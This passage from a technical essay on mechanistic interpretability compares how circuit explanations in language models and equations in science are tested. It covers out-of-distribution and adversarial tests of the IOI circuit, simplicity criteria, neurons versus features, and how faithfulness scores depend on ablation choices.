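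Testing further outside the training range doesn't always make the test stronger. The formulas x² and x² + log x, which Kahlmeyer and colleagues used as an example, differ by about 0.05% at x = 100 and by less than 0.001% at x = 1,000, but at x = 0.1 they give 0.01 and −2.29. Someone with data from large values of x should therefore test small ones. A good extrapolation test uses conditions where plausible rival formulas disagree, so designing one requires some idea of what the rivals are.

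Failure outside the training range can also be ambiguous. Under Hooke's law, a spring's force is proportional to its extension. A spring stretched too far stops following this law because its material begins to behave differently, but the law still holds for small extensions. A circuit explanation may likewise fail because the network behaves differently outside the training range, and this possibility is harder to dismiss than it is for springs.

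### Circuits on new prompts

A circuit's training range is the set of prompts researchers used to find it. On other prompts, the circuit should reproduce the full network's output, including its mistakes, so it can fail by giving correct answers where the network gives wrong ones.

This happened with one of the most studied circuits, which Wang and colleagues found in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, it finds the names in the text, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

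Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a sentence, "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice. In a third version Mary occurs three times. The described procedure should now fail, but the full model still prefers Mary to John with a probability of about 89% when each occurs twice. The researchers measured the preference for Mary as a difference in log probability, and faithfulness as the circuit's preference divided by the model's:

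| Mentions of Mary before the answer | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the model because the test replaces every path outside the circuit with average values. In the full model, the heads that detect repeated names can receive signals from every mention of either name. The circuit includes only the path from John's second mention, since no other name was repeated in the original prompts. No signal about Mary's repetition reaches these heads, so the circuit suppresses John as usual and answers "Mary". Anyone who counted only correct answers would have concluded that the circuit generalised almost perfectly.

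Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. They found all the original components, with extra connections from the additional words, and concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This conclusion holds for the components but not for the three-step procedure, which gives no reason to prefer Mary when both names are repeated.

### Looking for the worst case

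A circuit can also fail on some prompts from its original range without this showing in its average score. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They ran each circuit on 1,000 prompts and replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from each of 1,000 other prompts, which gave a million combinations. For each combination, they calculated the KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the model give every possible next word the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more.

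For the IOI circuit the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. The worst prompt looks ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them", and "Tiffany" isn't among the circuit's top three.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst cases often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Six of the ten worst cases fit this idea. But in all ten, the correct answer is a name usually given to women, while the names in the replacement prompt are ones usually given to men. Information about gender from outside the circuit could be at least as important. An adversarial search finds failures efficiently, but explaining them takes further experiments in which only one feature changes at a time.

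A large divergence isn't always a serious failure. Another of the three circuits completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the answer must be above 94. In its worst cases, the prompt had a late starting year, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement prompt had a very early one. In the ten worst, the circuit's first choice still matched the model's.

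Random sampling also cannot establish a true maximum. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,049 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, if the bound is set slightly above the sample's own 99th percentile. The remaining 1% of cases could still be much worse. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification to prove that a circuit stays faithful, within a chosen tolerance, over a continuous range of inputs. This removes the uncertainty from sampling, but the proof still covers only the range the researcher specified.

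### Changing the intervention

Researchers testing a circuit can change the prompt, and they can also change which other prompt supplies the activations that replace the rest of the network. This second choice has no close counterpart in a test of an equation, and it can affect the result as much as the first. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso required the replacement prompt to mention the same place and object as the original, the IOI circuit's average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59, though the maximum was still about 8.8.

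They defend the harsher version on the grounds that the published account of the circuit gives the place and object no role, so changing them should do no harm. The harsher version is a fair test of the account as a complete description of the model's output, but a less fair test of the narrower claim that the circuit explains the choice between two names, because the KL divergence also counts changes in the probability of every other word.

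*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a second range to check, the replacement values used in the intervention. It calls a circuit patching-robust if the circuit remains faithful while these values vary continuously within set limits, and notes that even small changes in them can undermine faithfulness.

An intervention can also put the network itself into an unusual state. Removing the heads that output the name in the IOI task causes backup heads to partly replace their function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding these backups and tests it against eight backup heads documented in earlier work and on two additional prompt templates. A circuit that omits the backups may describe the intact network well but predict the effect of removing a head badly. This counts as a failure only if the circuit was meant to explain the network's response to damage as well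 as its undisturbed computation.

### When the network changes its mechanism

A physicist usually expects the same law to hold in the next experiment. A network's weights also stay the same from prompt to prompt, but the parts of the network that matter can change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found this even within the ordinary IOI task.

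The ACC++ method traces a separate circuit for each prompt. It starts from an attention head that attends to a particular word and divides the information reaching that head into small signals, each from one earlier component and along one direction. It then removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

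In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the recipient of the object is named first or second. Head 9.9, one of the heads that output the answer, appears in both groups but receives very different signals. These signals mark the recipient's name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, and carry more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

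A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' statistical test for interpretability. The exact descriptions are therefore tentative, but the grouping doesn't depend on them. The grouping is also consistent with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the same components reappear on new prompts, since the same components can do a job using different information. So whether the mechanism has changed depends partly on whether one compares components or the signals between them.

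So a network can switch mechanism when the prompts change, and a circuit that fails on new prompts may still be correct for the original ones, as Hooke's law is for small extensions. But this defence could excuse any failure unless there is separate evidence that the network switched. Researchers can look for that evidence by checking whether the full network's components behave differently on the new prompts. Nainani and colleagues did this and found that several heads, including those that output the name, changed what they attended to in the full network but hardly changed in the isolated circuit, so the network was responding to something the circuit left out.

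The defence doesn't apply to the basketball prompt, because that prompt follows the original template. The circuit and its published explanation failed there within the range they were supposed to cover. Researchers can state which prompts and interventions an explanation covers before they run new tests. If they narrow that range after each failure, the explanation may remain correct, but it will explain less and less of what the network does.

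## Does a simpler model explain more?

Researchers prefer short equations in equation discovery and small circuits in neural networks. They argue that a simpler model is less likely to fit noise, more likely to be true, and easier to understand. The claim about noise has good mathematical support, but the claims about truth and understanding depend on things that a count of terms leaves out, such as the choice of variables and what the reader already knows.

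### Fewer terms, less noise

Suppose a researcher fits two equations to the same 100 data points. One has three terms and a residual sum of squares (the total squared error) of 1.00. The other adds three more terms and lowers the sum to 0.97. An extra term can't make a least-squares fit worse, so some improvement was certain. Three useless terms would on average remove about 3% of the error from 100 noisy points, because each extra coefficient absorbs about a hundredth of the noise. The improvement is no larger than chance would produce.

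Information criteria turn this reasoning into a score, where lower is better. For m observations, k fitted coefficients, a residual sum of RSS and normally distributed noise, the two best-known criteria are Akaike's (AIC) and the Bayesian one (BIC):

AIC = m ln(RSS/m) + 2k

BIC = m ln(RSS/m) + k ln m

Going from three terms to six changes the scores as follows:

| | Change from better fit | Change from extra terms | Total change |
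|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −3.0 | +6.0 | +3.0 |
| BIC | −3.0 | +13.8 | +10.8 |

Both criteria favour the three-term equation. The six-term equation would need a residual sum below 0.94 to score better under AIC and below 0.87 under BIC. With 10,000 data points, the same 3% improvement would lower both scores by about 305, far more than either penalty, so both criteria would favour the six-term equation. This is the right choice, because chance alone would reduce the error by only about 0.03%.

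AIC is more lenient than BIC. A single useless term improves the AIC score about 16% of the time, however much data there is. It improves the BIC score about 3% of the time with 100 data points and 0.2% with 10,000. If the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, BIC will almost certainly select it once there is enough data. This doesn't hold when the library lacks the right term, as the pendulum's does. A large library also creates more chances for error. Of 50 useless, uncorrelated candidate terms, about eight would improve the AIC score.

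Minimum description length arrives at a similar penalty by treating a model as a way to compress data. Imagine sending the measurements to a colleague by first sending the equation and then the errors it leaves. The best equation is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

With m observations, it makes sense to send each coefficient to a precision of about 1/√m, which takes about ½ log₂ m bits. In the example, the three extra coefficients take 10.0 bits and shorten the list of errors by 2.2 bits. Apart from the units, this is the BIC comparison. But the message also has to include which terms are in the equation. Specifying three terms from a library of 20 takes 10.2 bits and specifying six takes 15.2, so the longer equation needs another 5 bits. The standard forms of AIC and BIC leave out this penalty for searching.

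Mangan, Kutz and colleagues used AIC to choose among the equations that SINDy produces at different thresholds (*Model selection for dynamical systems via sparse regression and information criteria*, 2017). They simulated each equation, compared the result with new recordings, and ranked the equation by Δ, the gap between its AIC score and the lowest one. By convention, a model has strong support if Δ is 2 or less, weak support if it is between 4 and 7, and none if it is 10 or more.

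For the law dx/dt = x − 0.2x³ − 0.1x⁴ and a library of powers of x up to the fifth, only 63 equations are possible, so Mangan and colleagues could score them all. The true equation had strong support and the others had none. On the Lorenz system with very little noise, the true seven-term model again had strong support. One other model, which differed only by an extra constant of 0.0000085 in the first equation, had weak support. With more noise, wrong models gained support too, and eventually SINDy stopped producing the true model, so it never received an AIC score. The best-scoring model always has a Δ of zero, even if all the models fit badly, so Mangan and colleagues recommend checking the actual error as well.

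Their results with few recordings are less reliable. They count each recording as one observation. With two fresh recordings, they report, a wrong one-term model beat the true Lorenz model, while with four the true model won. However, they add a standard correction for small samples, 2(k+1)(k+2)/(m−k−2), where k is the number of terms and m is the number of recordings. For seven terms and four recordings the denominator is −5, so the correction gives the longer model a bonus of about 29 points instead of a penalty, which may be why the true model won.

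Noise is a weaker reason to prefer small circuits, because researchers can read a network's output exactly and rarely run short of prompts. Suppose they treat the difference between circuit and network as noise, and adding one component reduces the squared error by 0.1% over a million prompts. BIC would favor adding it, because the fit term improves by 1,000 and the penalty rises by only 14. Adding every component that passes this test could leave them with most of the network. Overfitting is still possible when someone tries many circuits on a few hundred prompts, but using more prompts would fix that without a preference for small circuits.

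### Short in which variables?

In the dying oscillation, a change of coordinates removed only one term, but the effect can be much larger. Consider a point that spirals toward a circle of radius 1 while turning at a constant speed. In terms of its distance r from the centre and its angle θ, the law has three terms:

dr/dt = r − r³

dθ/dt = 1

In terms of x and y, the same motion takes eight:

dx/dt = x − y − x³ − xy²

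dy/dt = x + y − x²y − y³

The Lorenz system changes even more. It has seven terms in its usual variables, but if a researcher measured it along three axes tilted at arbitrary angles to the usual ones, the equations would generally have 24 of the 27 possible linear and quadratic terms. The motion would be just as predictable, but SINDy's assumption that few terms matter would be false.

Computer scientists have a partial answer to this problem. The length of the shortest program that produces some data differs between two programming languages by at most the length of a translator from one to the other. That length is fixed, so it hardly matters for a huge data set. But rival equations often differ by only a few terms, so the choice of language can easily decide which is shorter.

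If an equation is short in one set of variables, that is weak evidence that it is true. The evidence is stronger when the same variables give short laws for many different systems, as position and momentum do in mechanics, because nobody could have chosen them to suit each case. Philosophers of science make a similar point. In their summary of the literature, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026, *From Observation to Insight*) write that people generally value explanations that cover a broad range of phenomena with few principles.

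### Neurons or features?

Circuit researchers also have to choose their variables. The obvious choice is neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP computes between its two main steps. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary that it learns.

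A larger dictionary usually lets fewer features do the same work, so counting active features favours enormous dictionaries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, the description length is at most about

L₀(B + log₂ D)

For a published autoencoder on GPT-2 small, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376. The comparison overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variance and the 1,405 bits exclude its dictionary. At 8 bits per number, the dictionary adds about 150 million bits, so the autoencoder uses fewer bits in total only after roughly 39,000 tokens.

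A small example shows how counting features and counting bits can disagree. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or it can have three: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. Having three features always lowers the average number that are active, but whether it saves bits depends on how often A and B occur together:

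| How often A and B occur together | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (unrelated) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of the time (nearly always together) | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The features in the sparsest autoencoders looked like whole digits, and those in the densest looked like small fragments. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had features that resembled pen strokes, which can be combined to form many digits. This is encouraging, although digits are an easy case because people already know they consist of strokes.

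Description length can only rank the vocabularies that someone has thought to compare. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced single features with small blocks of features, so that one block can represent something that varies continuously, such as the direction of a curve. In the image model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single features, and the concepts found with blocks typically had two to four dimensions. In a simulation with known factors, block methods recovered 93% to 97% of each factor's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. But Fel and colleagues generated the simulated data from the structure their method assumes, so this result isn't evidence that real networks have that structure.

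In late 2026, several researchers argued for going back to neurons. They could build on *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Earlier studies had mostly judged neurons by an MLP's output, which is a matrix multiplied by the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. With an improved method for ranking neurons, they needed only about 200 neurons for nearly perfect scores, similar to the number of autoencoder features needed.

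The matrix had much the same effect on the circuit as tilting the axes has on the Lorenz equations. An important difference is that an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the network's own computation singles out these coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why the circuits are smaller. It is also a reason to use neurons that doesn't depend on how short the resulting description is. It doesn't extend to MLP outputs, where nothing in the architecture singles out particular coordinates.

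Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claim in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata thinks the field misread its main evidence for superposition, and that most apparent mixtures of unrelated meanings are related meanings that grew out of one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

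A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a related model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because it compared the passages with random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's activity with a simulation based on its description. This undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron.

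A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 parts has too many for a person to read. This is consistent with the 200-neuron circuit, because a model needs far more of its neurons to predict ordinary text than to choose between "has" and "have".

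*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, makes a different case for neurons. It describes each neuron by what it adds to the network's running total as well as by what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for Saint John. This neuron does one job when judged by its output, even though its inputs suggest two unrelated ones. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

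The John neuron shows that even with the units fixed, the length of a description can depend on which side of the unit it covers, so we can't choose between neurons and features by counting alone. Tests of what researchers can do with each vocabulary are more informative, but their results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

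### Kepler's laws before Newton

Even a short equation in well-chosen variables may not improve scientists' understanding. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, compared 16 equation-discovery papers. All of them connected interpretability with sparsity, but only two connected it with understanding the mechanism behind an equation. Rowan and Doostan argue that the field has confused interpretability with sparsity, and they use several thought experiments to distinguish them.

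The first concerns a beam fixed at one end, with a force F pushing on the free end. A sparse regression might find that the end moves by

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam stiffening when it bends a lot. The formula also implies that beyond F = λ₁/(2λ₂), pushing harder would bend the beam less, which the engineer would dismiss as an extrapolation error. If F were instead the hours a student spends studying and u the student's test score relative to the average, the equation would be just as short, but it would no longer be clear what the terms represent. The decline at high F could be an artefact or the effect of exhaustion. The engineer understood the equation because engineers already knew how beams behave.

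In another example, a program finds an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a fluid:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0

The second term describes the fluid carrying the substance, the third describes the substance spreading out, and the fourth describes a chemical reaction. Nobody recognises the last term. The term is short, and in the thought experiment the equation predicts new data, but a scientist can't learn from it what is happening in the fluid. Rejecting the term as unphysical wouldn't solve this, because a program that may return only familiar terms can't discover anything fundamentally new.

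History supplies a real case. By 1619, Kepler had published three laws: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size. These laws are about as simple as laws get, yet Kepler didn't know why they held. Newton derived them almost 70 years later. For a circular orbit of radius r around a mass M, the third law takes one line. Gravity has to supply the acceleration that keeps the planet on the circle, so GM/r² = v²/r, and substituting v = 2πr/T for a planet with a year of length T gives

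T² = (4π²/GM) r³

Astronomers learned more from the derivation than from the law alone. The constant, which is the ratio of r³ to T², depends on the mass at the centre, so Jupiter's moons must obey the same law with a different constant. The law also can't be exactly right, since a planet pulls on the Sun as well. For Jupiter, this changes the ratio by about 0.1%.

Rowan and Doostan therefore define a learned model as interpretable, whatever its length, if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills in an empirical part of a model derived that way, such as the stiffness of a material. What counts as basic depends on the field. An engineer may start from the laws of thermodynamics, which a statistical physicist would derive from the behaviour of molecules. On this view, the principles themselves have no interpretation, because there is nothing further to derive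 them from. Rowan and Doostan accept the awkward consequence that the most revolutionary discoveries would not be interpretable when they are made.

Rowan and Doostan's definition separates Kepler's position from Newton's well, but one weakness is that it accepts empirical parts too easily. It would count a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material as interpretable even if the formula were a large neural network, since everyone knows what its output means. A circuit researcher who learned only what a component is for would have a useful label for it, but no explanation of how it works.

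The other weakness is that a derivation can be reversed, while an explanation usually can't. In a classic example that Posner and colleagues repeat, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the Sun. One can also calculate the height from the shadow, but that doesn't explain why the pole is that tall, because a derivation explains only if it starts from the causes.

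Gambhir and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in different words. They call a model "interpretable" if people can follow its structure, which they compare to having a short description, and "explainable" if people can connect it to knowledge of the subject. One of their examples is the formula for how the density of dark matter falls with distance from the centre of a galaxy's halo. Astronomers understand what every parameter in it does, but they can't explain why the density follows this formula. Kepler's laws in 1619 would have been interpretable but not explainable by these definitions. Rowan and Doostan say the laws were not interpretable, but the two papers disagree mostly about what that word means.

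### Do the Hodgkin–Huxley equations explain?

Philosophers have a long-running version of this dispute about the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. The central equation gives the voltage V across the fibre's membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the applied current. The last three terms are currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current reverses. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and determine how easily the ions can pass. Hodgkin and Huxley chose equations for these three variables to fit their measurements. They used the equations to calculate that a pulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

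The philosopher Carl Craver has argued that Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations describe how the membrane's conductance changes but don't explain it. At the time, nobody knew what let the ions through. Hodgkin and Huxley themselves warned that the equations' good fit was not evidence for the physical picture they had in mind. On Craver's view, the explanation came later, when biologists discovered ion channels, proteins that open and close as the voltage changes.

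Critics such as Marcel Weber and Arnon Levy reply that the equations already explained the pulse. The equations show how it follows from the physics of charge and the timing of the conductances, with sodium rushing in before potassium flows out. They also predict what happens if an experimenter changes the voltage or an ion's concentration. Levy argues that leaving out molecular detail can be a legitimate abstraction, since the shape of the pulse depends on the total conductance and not on what each molecule looks like.

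The critics seem right that the equations explain the pulse, even if, as Craver seems right to say, they only describe the conductances that produce it. Similarly, an account in terms of attention heads may explain why a model chose one name over another, even if nobody knows how each head computes its output. Posner and colleagues go further and treat laws as mechanisms with an unusually broad scope. This simplifies the vocabulary, but it doesn't settle whether a particular equation has identified a cause.

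The equations also helped biologists find the mechanism. One would expect the factor n⁴ if potassium could pass only when four independent gates were all open. Hodgkin and Huxley noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted slightly better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication. Decades later, biologists found that potassium channels consist of four matching subunits. The preference for a simpler equation had led to the right number, though with some luck.

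Rowan and Doostan defend sparsity on similar grounds. A short equation that nobody understands could still be derived from a new theory later, as Kepler's laws were, and it then becomes a test of that theory. A neural network with thousands of fitted weights will almost certainly never be derived this way. But we can't always infer a mechanism from a short law. Chemists knew the simple gas laws for decades without learning from them how molecules behave.

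### Basic principles for a network

If understanding means deriving something from basic principles, circuit researchers need to know what the basic principles of a trained network are. Choosing the weights and the rules of arithmetic would make the task too easy, because anyone with a computer can derive every output from them. The whole network would then count as interpretable even though nobody understands it.

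A researcher might also explain a circuit by how the training data and the learning algorithm produced it, much as a biologist explains an organ partly by how natural selection produced it. But such a theory needs to specify what training selects. The forum essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) began as an attempt to treat circuits as units of selection. Its author came to think that the harder problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, and that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of.

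The most workable candidate at present may be a set of familiar operations, such as copying a token, comparing two signals or averaging over a text. An engineer treats thermodynamics as basic even though it can be broken down further, and researchers can treat these operations the same way. They can also derive predictions from them, as Gao and colleagues did when they correctly predicted that the bracket circuit would fail on very long lists. Such a derivation is closer to what Newton did for Kepler's laws than a low error or a small number of nodes is. A network may also use operations that nobody has catalogued, like the unfamiliar term in the transport equation. Researchers can still learn what such a component causes, before they can interpret it, by removing it and measuring what changes.

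What to treat as basic may also depend on the purpose of the explanation. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into components and describe how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now puts more weight on work that could help with safety within 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. The reasons are mostly practical, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, so the change is not evidence that the search for components has failed. Someone investigating an incident may reasonably start from "the model believed this was a test" without explaining the neurons behind that belief.

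## How are circuit explanations scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Nearly every score for a circuit comes from ablating components and measuring what changes. The score depends on how researchers ablate the components, and the better of two circuits doesn't always get the better score.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced three tests for the IOI circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To run the circuit alone, the researchers left the MLPs untouched and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that a name comes next but not which name it is.

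They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" is higher than that of "John" by d, the model gives "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John". For the full model M, the average difference F(M) was 3.56, a ratio of about 35. Faithfulness compares this with the circuit C:

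|F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. But a smaller circuit came closer, with a gap of 0.1. The smaller circuit left out the backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail, and the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right name.

A toy example explains why faithfulness can miss parts of a mechanism. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, although the network uses both. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when a researcher removes the same set of heads, K, from both:

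|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every K in C

In the toy example, let C be one of the two circuits and K the set of all its heads. Removing K leaves the network working but leaves C with no heads, so C fails the test.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to try them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. Then they built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. The largest gap they found this way was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The smaller circuit had seemed less complete than the larger one when tested on random sets, but both did about equally badly when the sets were built one head at a time.

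Minimality checks for unnecessary heads. For each head v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large for some K

The researchers may choose a different K for each head, so a backup head can pass when K contains the heads it replaces. Every head in the IOI circuit changed the result by at least 1% of F(M), which is a low threshold.

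A longer search can only make a circuit look less complete and more minimal, because completeness has to hold for every K and minimality for only one. Both scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the search was.

### What the search algorithms reward

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote an algorithm called ACDC to prune them:

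1. Start with the whole network and work back from the output to the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with other names.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the pruned network's predictions and the full model's.
4. If the increase is below a threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise restore it. Then try the next one.

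On the task of completing a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC favors small circuits whose output stays close to the model's, but these circuits can be incomplete. In the toy example, it would delete the first circuit piece by piece, because the second still gives the right answer, and then keep the second. As with SINDy, a deleted part never returns. If the user replaces the KL divergence with the logit difference, ACDC also deletes the negative heads, because removing them improves the score. Even with the KL divergence, Conmy and colleagues recovered those heads only at very small thresholds.

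Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of every replacement from slopes, which a computer can calculate for all connections in one backward pass:

effect ≈ (replacement signal − original signal) × slope of the score

The estimate fails when the slope changes between the signal's original value and its replacement. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. If the signal is 3 and its replacement is 0, the score falls by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over the path from 3 to 0. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct answer, −1.

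Other methods learn what to prune. Edge subnetwork probing (Edge-SP) gives each connection an adjustable weight and uses gradient descent to reduce both the divergence and the number of connections. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program by reinforcement learning to prune GPT-2 small, rewarding it for increases in

w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k of K candidate connections remain, f is the circuit's faithfulness, τ is the target, and w and λ are weights. Once the circuit reaches the target, the program gains only by making it smaller.

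Khadka also ran checks that aren't part of the reward. Removing the circuit from the model destroyed the behaviour, which wouldn't happen if an identical second circuit remained. Random circuits of the same size failed completely, but this is a weak check because a few hundred random connections will almost never do a task. The circuits contained most of the heads that earlier studies had identified, including 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement.

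### Testing what the parts compute

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a more demanding test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It tests a claim about what the parts compute as well as which parts matter. The researcher states which features of the input each part depends on. A program then replaces each part's activation with its value on another input that has the same features. If the claim is right, the network should perform as well as before.

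For the quotation-mark circuit from the first section, the claim might be that the signal copied to the end of the text depends only on whether the opening mark is single or double. Scrubbing would replace that signal with one from a different piece of code that opens with the same kind of mark. If the signal also carried the length of the text, and the network used that length, performance would drop.

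One part can affect the output along several paths, and the claim may differ for each, so scrubbing gives every path its own replacement. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that this growth often makes scrubbing impractical.

The score also doesn't reward claims for being specific. A claim that every part of the network depends on the whole input allows each input to be replaced only by itself, so the network performs exactly as before and the claim passes. A high score is informative only if the claim allowed many replacements that could have lowered the score.

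### One circuit, many scores

Researchers who ablate what lies outside a circuit must choose whether to replace whole components or single connections, whether to do so at every token position or only some, and whether to substitute zeros, averages or activations from another prompt (resampling). Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

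Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit. The original method gives 87%. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. They find this especially worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

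The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 83%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 60%, which average 130%. The second method also gave a much higher score for the IOI circuit. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's difference, which can happen when the model's difference is close to zero.

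Some of these choices change the question a researcher is asking. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a network built by Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into a transformer's weights. At each position, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling that connection therefore changes nothing, while setting its signal to zero breaks the network. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

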